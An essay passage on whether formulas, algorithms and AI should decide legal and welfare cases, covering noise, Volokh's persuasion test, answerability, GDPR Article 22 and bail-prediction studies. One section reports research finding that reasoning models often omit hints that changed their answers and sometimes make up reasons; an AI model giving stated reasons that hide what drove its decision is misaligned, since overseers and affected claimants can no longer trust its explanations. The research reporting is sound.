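| Later ratings of Oregon students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, so its ratings probably varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The other rows don't have this problem.

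Random weights do so well because the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to consider but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

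His crudest formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts, because one woman decided to file for divorce after seeing her totals. A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which is a bigger worry when a public office acts on the prediction.

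Meehl knew that a formula could miss something obvious. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. Nadia's six weeks in the hospital are the same kind of exception. But people also see exceptions where there are none. Dawes recounts that a hospital stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better overall. Overruling a formula helps only if people are right often enough about which cases are exceptions.

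All this evidence supports simple formulas that use facts people have already coded. A neural network that reads a claimant's letters might do better, but it would have to be tested separately.

### Noise

Psychologists have also replaced experts with formulas that imitate them. They estimate how much weight an expert gives each fact from how her predictions vary with the facts, then use those weights to predict in her place. In the Illinois study, every formula predicted grades better than the person it imitated, probably because a formula applies the expert's policy the same way each time, whereas she is sometimes tired or distracted.

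Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind *noise*, in their 2021 book of that name. It includes one person's inconsistency and also differences between people deciding the same case. *Bias* is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Together they give the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is five years, and one judge would give three years and another seven. Their errors are −2 and +2, which average zero, so there is no bias. The noise is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. A rule that always gives six years is biased by 1 but has no noise, so its mean squared error is 1. Although the judges are right on average, a burglar who gets seven years still serves two years too many, however short another burglar's sentence is.

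Human judges can disagree widely. The former British justice secretary Robert Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, cites an audit of American asylum decisions in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. These are extreme examples, and the two judges probably didn't hear identical claims, but differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain most of the gap. A 1974 study of sentencing ruled out such differences by giving 50 federal judges the same files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

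A consistent rule can still be worse than noisy judges, because cases differ. If the right sentences for two burglars are two years and eight years, a rule that gives both of them six years is wrong by four years and two years, so its mean squared error is 10. Judges whose sentences are always two years too long or too short have a mean squared error of 4. To do better than the judges, the rule needs to respond to most of the differences that matter.

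A court can also reduce noise without a machine by having several judges decide independently and averaging their sentences, which divides noise² by the number of judges. The average of four judges like those in the first example would have a mean squared error of 4/4 = 1, the same as the rule's. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend averaging independent judgements, although paying four judges for every burglary case would be expensive.

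A neural network's decisions can be noisy too. A language model's decision may change with its random choice of words or with the wording of a letter. An office would have to measure this, for instance by submitting the same claim several times in different words.

### Volokh's persuasion test

A machine that replaced a judge would have to write opinions, unlike a formula that predicts grades. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) to test such a machine by the opinions it writes. If they are good enough, he argues, courts should in principle accept the machine as a judge, however it produces them.

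In Volokh's test, a program and perhaps ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. Volokh names the test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who beat a steam drill. Henry's victory didn't matter much to the railway, which needed a drill better than its average worker.

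Volokh chose persuasion because experts disagree about which decisions are wise or correct. The program also uses persuasiveness to choose a result. For each possible result, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can and estimates how persuasive that opinion is. It then adopts the result whose opinion scores highest. If it estimates that its best opinion for stopping Nadia's allowance would persuade four panellists in ten, and its best opinion for continuing the allowance would persuade seven, the program continues it.

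This proposal conflicts with Cantwell Smith's view of judgement. Volokh answers a similar objection from Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who argue that following a rule means taking part in a human social practice, and that a machine without a childhood can't do this. Volokh imagines a Judge Hal, which applies the legal rules step by step, and a Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against past cases. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, he thinks it shouldn't matter that only Hal follows rules. In a lecture reported by Axios (*Can judging be automated?*, 2018), he said it would be hard to justify preferring judges shown to do worse work.

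A persuasive opinion can be wrong, but Volokh argues that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, and that a panellist who is truly persuaded thinks the result is correct. A program built to persuade might still improve faster than the judges' ability to resist it. The organisers could check by having the program argue for results they had good reason to think wrong, and counting how often the panel noticed.

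Persuasiveness is also a poor test of whether an opinion has the facts right. If an opinion mentions only that Nadia was away for 42 days, refusing her may look sound. Volokh therefore proposes a separate test of fact-finding that uses recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know the truth.

Ten cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. A program that makes a serious error in one case in 20 has about a 60% chance of getting through ten without one. Volokh would not rely on a single contest, though. He would start with programs that draft opinions for judges, and promote them only if the judges almost never had to revise the drafts. A low revision rate would be convincing only if the judges had read the drafts carefully, because judges who had stopped checking would also rarely revise them.

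He would also let businesses try machine arbitrators by agreement before anyone had to accept a machine judge. He thinks American courts would need constitutional changes before they could use machine judges. His main practical concern is that people might hack the program or find arguments that exploit its glitches.

### Delay and cost

Even a program that was no better than a judge might be worth using if it were faster and cheaper. Buckland reports that the Crown Courts of England and Wales, which try serious crimes, ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. A correct decision may come too late to be much use, for instance if someone wins an appeal after a year but has already had to give up their flat. Buckland also thinks that automated decisions could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

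A small change in capacity can make a large difference to a backlog. If a tribunal receives 1,000 appeals a month and decides 950, its backlog grows by 600 a year. If a program settled another 100 routine appeals a month, the backlog would shrink by 600 a year.

This argument is strongest where a shortage of judges' time causes the delay. A Crown Court trial also needs a jury, lawyers, witnesses and a courtroom, which a machine judge would not supply. Buckland notes that England already handles some traffic offences and money claims digitally, and he makes the more modest suggestion that a trained clerk or a program could deal with thousands of formulaic matters.

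Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) predicts that overburdened courts will find it hard to resist AI that can analyse cases quickly. But Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor who has studied the false legal information that language models generate, compares the technology to playing Russian roulette with the law in Stanford Law School's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*, which is about a courthouse trial of it. Speed helps only if correcting the program's mistakes takes less time than the program saves. A quick automated decision with a right to a prompt human appeal might capture much of the benefit, but it would not fully replace the judge.

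### Is there a right sentence?

Bias can be measured only against a right answer. A prediction that a firm will go bankrupt can be checked against what happens to the firm, but no later event shows that a burglar should have got five years rather than four. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases have a right answer, while H. L. A. Hart thought that general rules inevitably leave some cases open, so judges have to choose. If Hart is right, three years and seven years might both be reasonable sentences, and it would be wrong to call the difference between them an error.

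People can object to noise even without knowing the right answer. If two burglars with the same record commit the same offence, and one gets four more years because of which judge heard the case, there are grounds for complaint. But the complaint is about unequal treatment, which a rule giving everyone 12 years would fix as well as a rule giving everyone six. Without knowing the right sentence, researchers can measure noise but not bias, so they can't show that the rule makes smaller errors overall than judges do.

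Volokh's test avoids this problem because it requires only the panel's agreement. It therefore depends on the panellists' own judgement, and a lenient panel might approve a different program from a severe one. Buckland adds that some disagreement between judges is useful in common-law countries, where the law develops as judges interpret it in new circumstances. This is a reason to have people decide cases that raise new questions of law, but it hardly justifies large differences between sentences for routine burglaries.

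### The same mistake in every case

Replacing many judges with one program can turn noise into bias. Suppose the right sentence is five years, and an agency has to buy one of two programs, one that always gives three years and one that always gives seven. Whichever it buys, the mean squared error is 4, the same as with the two judges. But everyone now gets the same sentence, so comparing cases no longer reveals the error.

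Buckland describes a study in which programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same driving data. Even a simple law left the programmers with choices, presumably including whether a driver who stays above the limit for ten minutes has committed one offence or several.

Defenders of automation can reply that a single program is easier to repair. Once someone notices that it mishandles hospital stays, one change can correct every later case, whereas retraining hundreds of officials would take years and might not work. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is probably easier when many officials make the decisions. Some would probably continue the allowance for carers like Nadia, and a carer who lost hers could point to those decisions on appeal. Buckland also warns that a program can harm people faster than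 anyone can put it right. To benefit from easy repairs, an agency therefore has to keep looking for errors.

### Predicting and deciding

The psychologist Robert Holt suggested in 1970 that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgement. Dawes replied that if we understand someone, we should surely have some ability to predict what she will do. This seems right, but an accurate prediction doesn't determine what to do.

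Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that Nadia has stopped caring for her son. If the office stops her allowance, it has a 10% chance of wronging a carer, compared with a 90% chance of wasting money if it keeps paying. Stopping the allowance does less expected harm only if wronging a carer is less than nine times as bad as wasting the money, and the office can't use the formula to determine whether it is.

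Dawes describes a public decision in which people chose the criteria and a formula combined the ratings. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them. The policymakers cared about whether a bullet would stop someone from firing back, how badly it would injure him, and whether it would endanger bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. Because the policymakers could not agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three points equally. They found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it.

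The new bullet was better than the old one whatever the weights. But Dawes mentions eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and safety. Choosing among these meant weighing a police officer's safety against injuries to other people. Giving the two equal weight may have been a convenient compromise, but it was also a moral choice.

Dawes thought that formulas could improve this part of a decision by making people state what they value. In 1970 he suggested that his university use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee found that it couldn't defend making the cuts by intuition and adopted a points system. A public body could similarly debate in the open how much weight to give each factor, then let a program apply those weights.

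That would still leave decisions that aren't predictions. Whether Nadia provided "substantial care" depends on what she did and what those words mean in law. Nothing that happens later will show whether the office decided correctly, so the 136 studies are a poor guide to whether a person or a program would decide better.

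## The case that public decisions need an answerable human

When no later event can show whether an office decided correctly, people have to rely on how it reached the decision and who is responsible for it. Even if a program decided carers' claims as accurately as the best officials do, some philosophers and lawyers would object to leaving the decisions to it. Nadia might want reasons that she can dispute, or an official who has to answer for stopping her allowance. She might want a judge who lives under the same law as she does, or at least an assurance that voters control whoever or whatever decides. Putting a human official in charge of every case is one way to meet these demands, but a good procedure might be enough for some.

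In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Tasioulas leaves equity and mercy aside and tests machine judges on consistency with the law, the value that should suit them best because a program never gets tired or takes bribes. Lon Fuller's eight requirements of the rule of law include that laws be general, clear and public in advance. They also include *congruence*, which means that officials apply the rules they have announced. Tasioulas argues that congruence also concerns how officials reach their decisions. Governments announce rules so that people can reason about what to do, and he thinks officials who apply those rules should also treat people as able to reason.

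Tasioulas borrows an illustration from Plato, who described two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The free doctor asks the patient about the illness, explains the treatment and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Both might prescribe the same medicine. Tasioulas thinks a system trained on a vast number of past cases resembles the slave doctor.

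### Reasons that a claimant can dispute

A letter telling Nadia that her claim scored 0.31 gives her nothing to argue with. If the letter says that she spent 42 days away and the limit is 28, she can reply that she was at her son's bedside, or that the office miscounted the days. Reasons also help her see whether anyone considered what she wrote.

Tasioulas doubts that machine-learning systems can supply such reasons. The company that owns a system may keep its workings secret, or they may be too technical for a claimant to follow. Even a clear explanation may not justify the decision. He mentions Lex Machina, which is said to predict the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. The fact that a party's lawyers usually lose before a particular judge might be an excellent basis for a prediction, but it does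 not justify ruling against that party.

Language models weaken these objections because they can write a letter in plain English that applies the right law to the right facts. A claimant who finds a mistake in the letter needs a way to get the decision changed, and the most obvious way is to ask a person.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a human make the decision. The hardest case for his position is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems to follow that everyone in Taylor's position should have access to such a person.

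Huq replies that people the program refused correctly will appeal too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from the Catherines. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 40 of those 50 people appeal, along with 200 people it refused correctly. A reviewer who gets 90% of appeals right restores 36 rightful claims and grants 20 undeserved ones, so errors fall from 50 to 34. A reviewer who gets 80% right restores 32 and grants 40 undeserved ones, so errors rise to 58.

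This is a good argument against assuming that review always reduces errors. But even the worse reviewer cuts the number of people wrongly refused from 50 to 18, and a public office might reasonably accept 40 undeserved payments to achieve that. Huq would answer that the money could have gone to someone in need. He also expects wealth and education to affect who appeals, which is plausible, as Nadia might not find time to appeal while she is sleeping in a hospital chair.

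He would rather repair the system, which helps everyone with the same problem, but he accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, might help to diagnose faults. He also points out that new reasons are irrelevant where the law has already fixed which facts count. If the 28-day rule has no exceptions, Nadia's reason for being away is irrelevant, but she could still show that the office had confused her with another carer.

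*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Such a right does not always need a human reviewer. A second program with access to better records might have cleared Catherine Taylor. A human reviewer is more useful when the claimant gives a reason that the program's designers did not anticipate, though how much more useful depends on how well the program handles unfamiliar reasons.

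### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the letter to Nadia correctly cites her 42 days away, but the program would have continued her allowance despite the absence if she had lived in a different postcode. The stated reason is legally sound, so she would probably lose an appeal. Someone could discover the injustice only by comparing her case with that of a carer elsewhere who kept the allowance after the same absence.

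An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Tasioulas worries that a machine's justification may have played no part in its decision, especially if a separate system wrote the justification afterwards. He calls this a "fool's gold version" of the real thing. Volokh had avoided the problem by asking a machine judge only for reasons that support its result, whether or not they explain how the machine reached it.

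The reasons a model writes out before it decides can omit something that affected the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint switched a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

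Planted hints are rather artificial. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and then, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The improvement is encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions, so a program that consistently favoured one postcode would pass it.

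These models are now more than a year old, and the questions were not legal cases. Beger and colleagues found that models' answers to ConceptARC puzzles nearly always followed from the rules the models stated, which suggests that stated reasons are often informative. But in Lindsey's 2026 experiment with the word "bread", a model sometimes claimed to have meant a word he had inserted, and made up a reason.

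People do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had just rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

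A quick choice between two faces is very different from a judge's written opinion, and the rates for people and models measure different things, so they do not show whether people or models give more faithful reasons. They do show that the reasons people give can also be unfaithful. Tasioulas accepts that judges' explanations may often be rationalisations, but he thinks that a shared human nature helps people to interpret one another. That helps somewhat in guessing what a judge overlooked, but it may also make a false explanation more convincing.

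A judge's reasons can be valuable even if they don't fully describe how she reached her ruling. If she can't write a convincing justification for the ruling she had in mind, she may have to change it. If she writes that hospital stays don't count as absence, the next carer can hold the court to that. Huq sees a similar commitment in a program, because people choose its data and goals for reasons, and those choices apply to everyone. However, a reason for choosing certain training data isn't a reason for stopping Nadia's allowance.

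Huq also observes that public bodies often give no reasons for their decisions. The US Supreme Court, for instance, declines to hear most cases without saying why. But a lower court's decision then normally stands, often with reasons attached, whereas a claimant whose allowance is taken away without reasons has no explanation.

In one respect a program is easier to check than a person. An auditor can change the postcode in Nadia's file, run the program again to see whether the result changes, and repeat the test on thousands of other files. The same test would not work well on an official, who would remember the first version of the file. The demand for faithful reasons is therefore a reason to prefer a process that outsiders can test, and not by itself a reason to prefer a human decider. Nadia could hardly do this testing alone.

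### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas thinks that even a program whose reasons were good and faithful could not take responsibility for a decision as a human judge can. A judge commits herself to the law, to applying it as it stands and to the particular decision. She can take responsibility for these commitments because she can step back and ask whether she ought to make them. A litigant who loses may strongly disagree with her ruling and still value that she stands behind it. Tasioulas argues that current AI systems cannot make such commitments, and neither could the more capable ones that researchers such as Stuart Russell anticipate, because they would pursue whatever goals people gave them.

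Defenders of automation can reply that people designed the program and decided to use it, so they can answer for it. Tasioulas agrees that these people are responsible, but finds their responsibility too diffuse. A minister can explain why the government automated the carer's allowance. But if Nadia asks why the government stopped *her* allowance, the minister can describe how the system treats such cases but did not decide hers.

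The kind of decider Nadia needs depends on what she wants from an answerable official. If she wants her money back, the office can pay it, whoever or whatever made the mistake. If she wants the fault repaired or an incompetent manager dismissed, the office needs clear lines of responsibility but not a human decision in each case. Only the wish for someone who personally stands behind the decision clearly requires a decider who can make commitments.

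Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even when they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her remark is anecdotal, and we can't tell from it how many extra errors the offenders would accept. If officials wrongly decided 5% of 10,000 claims and a program wrongly decided 2%, using officials would give everyone a person to hold to account, but 300 more people would be wronged. Tasioulas doesn't say whether that would be worth it, and he thinks the trade-off has to be judged separately for each kind of decision.

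Huq doubts that a human decider always treats people with more dignity. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her and decides the case in minutes. An impersonal program might spare her that. He mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Choosing to talk to a chatbot is not much like having a program stop your income, but he is right that a human encounter can be degrading.

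An official may also sign a decision without really making it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

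The referee is formally answerable for every ruling. But she could hardly read a long transcript in five minutes, and only disagreeing with the tool leads to an investigation, which gives her a reason to agree. A claimant could hold her to account in the sense that her name is on the letter, but might get little explanation beyond what the tool wrote. If answerability is worth having, the referee needs enough time and independence to form her own view.

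### A judge who lives under the same law

Reciprocity, as Tasioulas calls it, is the most distinctively human of the grounds. Citizens plan their lives around the law, and officials decide cases by the same law, so each side recognises the other as able to reason about it. In a trial, the parties argue that they kept to the law, and the judge responds to their arguments. Tasioulas thinks this relationship is valuable both between human beings in general and between members of one political community. Juries extend it by letting people with no legal training take part in judging.

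A program could take Nadia's arguments into account, but it would not share her position, because it will never need a carer's allowance or have to obey the rule it applies to her. Requiring it to answer every point she makes would achieve much of the purpose of a dialogue. But if the value of dialogue lies in the relationship between two people who live under the same law, the program could not provide it, however good its replies.

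It is hard to say how much this relationship is worth in ordinary administration. A claimant whose file is decided in five minutes by an unseen official experiences little partnership. Tasioulas answers that human adjudication can at least live up to the ideal. That possibility is a good reason to improve hearings, but it offers little to someone whose own hearing falls far short.

Huq looks in American law for a right to participate and does not find a strong one. Criminal defendants have a right to represent themselves, but most choose a lawyer, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal participation. This example does not fully answer Tasioulas's point, because a defendant who lets her lawyer speak may still want a person to hear her case.

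Huq is also not persuaded by the hope that a human judge might show mercy, since nobody has a right to mercy. He suspects that wanting a human to decide may be largely a preference about style, which later generations might not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that people's preference for human decisions may fade. But if reciprocity has the value that Tasioulas claims, it would keep that value even if people stopped preferring human decisions, just as secret trials would still be unfair if people got used to them.

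### Democratic authority

An official who uses discretion settles a question the legislature left open. If she decides that overnight hospital stays count as care, she has made a small piece of public policy. Voters did not choose her, but they elected the people who gave her that power and can take it away. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court whom Tasioulas cites, describes a widespread fear that machine adjudication escapes democratic accountability.

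Using a program to decide cases need not weaken voters' control. A parliament could set the program's criteria in public and order changes to them, which might give voters more control than they have over hundreds of officials with private habits. But this only works if the representatives make the policy choices. If a contractor sets the weight that the program gives to hospital stays, or the weight emerges from training on old cases, then nobody with a mandate has chosen it. Democratic control therefore requires people to decide what the program should do and to be able to stop it, but not to decide each case.

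Automation makes each decision cheaper, so a government may make more of them. Huq gives the example of a drone that can kill without a human operator. A benefits office could similarly open ten times as many fraud inquiries. Requiring an official for each decision slows the state down, which may or may not be desirable. Tasioulas raises a separate concern, that people who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to criticise the program that does, leaving voters with a power that nobody knows how to use.

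Huq replies that audits or other political institutions could provide the necessary checks. He also doubts that scattered individuals with a right to human review could do much about a powerful state. Both points seem fair, but audits depend on auditors who know what a good decision looks like, and that seems hard to learn without ever making such decisions themselves.

Democratic control can also mean choosing a less accurate method. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave in to pressure from residents, and the human method that replaced the tool found far fewer defective pipes. The residents had the authority to insist on the change, though it was probably a mistake.

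Public support may also help to establish a new right. Shany (2023) examines the proposed human right to a human decision by asking how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights before. He identifies moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. He is describing what has worked in the past, so having all three would not refute Huq's objections.

### Where the law draws the line

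The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to set out when solely automated decisions are allowed.

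Article 22 applies regardless of what a machine understands. It covers a program that compares two dates as well as one that writes legal opinions, and it would still apply to a machine with a perfect grasp of social security law. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes that people have claimed for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them. He wants the law to protect human agency by other means as well as a human in the loop.

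An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. On this reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a program's decisions if a referee nearly always signed what the program drafted.

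American law has no equivalent of Article 22, but Huq sees tentative moves towards one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge may consult the score but must have other grounds for the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include effective human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amending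 legislation has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to AI used in courts, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

According to the preamble, such systems are labelled high-risk because they could affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. A machine's lack of understanding might be one reason to fear those effects, but someone who thought machines understood the law perfectly could still want people to make the final decision.

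Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A *margin of assessment* is an area where the courts accept an authority's own view of how a legal term applies, as they often do with examination marks.

The distinction in section 35a is similar to Kant's distinction between applying a rule and judging, but not the same. "Substantial care" is vague, so applying it takes judgement. Under German law, however, the courts normally decide for themselves what a vague term means, without deferring to the authority. The wording of section 35a could therefore allow a program to decide whether Nadia provided substantial care, if another law permitted it. The section reserves for officials the choices that the law has entrusted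 to the authority, even easy ones, but it doesn't reserve every hard decision. One could defend it by claiming that machines can't exercise discretion. The democratic argument supports it just as well, because the legislature gave those choices to an office whose staff answer to a minister.

Huq draws a rather similar line, though he starts from the opposite position. He argues that machines are suitable for predictions where there is plenty of relevant data, but not for decisions with an ethical element, now or in the foreseeable future. Where machines are suitable, he would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which requires, at a minimum, a system that has sound training data and meets the industry's usual standards. Unlike section 35a, his limit depends on what machines can do. It is less secure than it was in 2020, because language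 models can now at least set out both sides of an ethical question.

The rule closest to a claim about minds among these comes from an Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum that included the interest. He paid it, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on.

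Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to take account of automated systems, which can produce decisions without a human mental process at the time, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them. Under the majority's rule, the office was not bound by its own letter, so requiring a human mental process worked against the citizen in this case.

The court found only that no official had made up his mind, and a letter typed from the wrong template would have raised the same problem. It did not find that computers cannot understand tax law. But if a decision always needs a mental process, a fully automated decision is valid only if the machine has such a process or a statute makes one unnecessary. Parliament has passed such a statute for some benefits. Australia's social security legislation lets the responsible official arrange for a computer program to make decisions,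 and treats those decisions as the official's own.

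## Whether algorithms decide better than judges

Bail is one of the few legal decisions that can be partly checked against what happens later. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, mostly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Court records show whether a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. Researchers have therefore used bail more than any other decision to test whether algorithms decide better than judges.

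### What jailed defendants would have done

Comparing algorithms with judges is difficult because of the *selective labels* problem, which is that records show how defendants behaved after release only for those a judge chose to release. If an algorithm gives a low risk score to a man the judge jailed, no record can show whether the algorithm or the judge was right. Assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files is unsafe, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom.

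Researchers can get around the problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 14 of the 80 miss court. Researchers use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and treat the ten riskiest as if they had been jailed. Because the judge actually released those ten, researchers know how many of them missed court. If seven did, then 11 of the remaining 80 did. Both groups now have 80 of 100 defendants released, but three fewer people missed court in the group chosen with the algorithm.

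This comparison assumes that the two groups of 100 were alike to begin with. That is reasonable if the court assigns cases by lottery or to whichever judge is on duty, but not if the strict judge works weekend nights and gets more serious cases.

The lenient judge also chose the first ten people to jail, and the algorithm starts from her choices. If she was unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, she deserves some of the credit for the algorithm's results. The comparison also covers only what happens when an algorithm jails more people than she did, so it can't show whether any of her ten could have been released safely.

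### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges, using the records of about 555,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, not a deep network. These trees are small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about a defendant's record. The computer builds them one after another, so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

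Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the city had jailed the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, it could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. Both estimates involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the comparison between lenient and strict judges can't establish them. The researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. The comparison was designed to avoid that assumption, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

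New York judges were supposed to base bail on the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so missed court dates are close to the outcome they were meant to predict. But a judge who jailed a man because she feared he would hurt his wife would look like a poor predictor by this measure, even if her fear was justified.

In a later study of New York bail decisions, Ashesh Rambachan gave a more cautious estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

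### COMPAS and 400 people on the internet

The best-known evidence against risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It uses answers to 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, to produce scores from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders don't know whether it just adds up weighted answers or does something more complicated, as *Psychological AI* points out. However, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and is very unlikely to be a deep network.

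Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited 400 people through a website that pays for small tasks. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving their sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. About 48% of the defendants reoffended by the study's measure, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 52% of the time.

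In a reply, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues read the same figures as a success for COMPAS, which did three percentage points better than the average individual and about as well as groups of 20 people who pooled their answers. The difference from the average individual is real but small, and it doesn't justify a court paying for a 137-question tool if two facts predict about as well.

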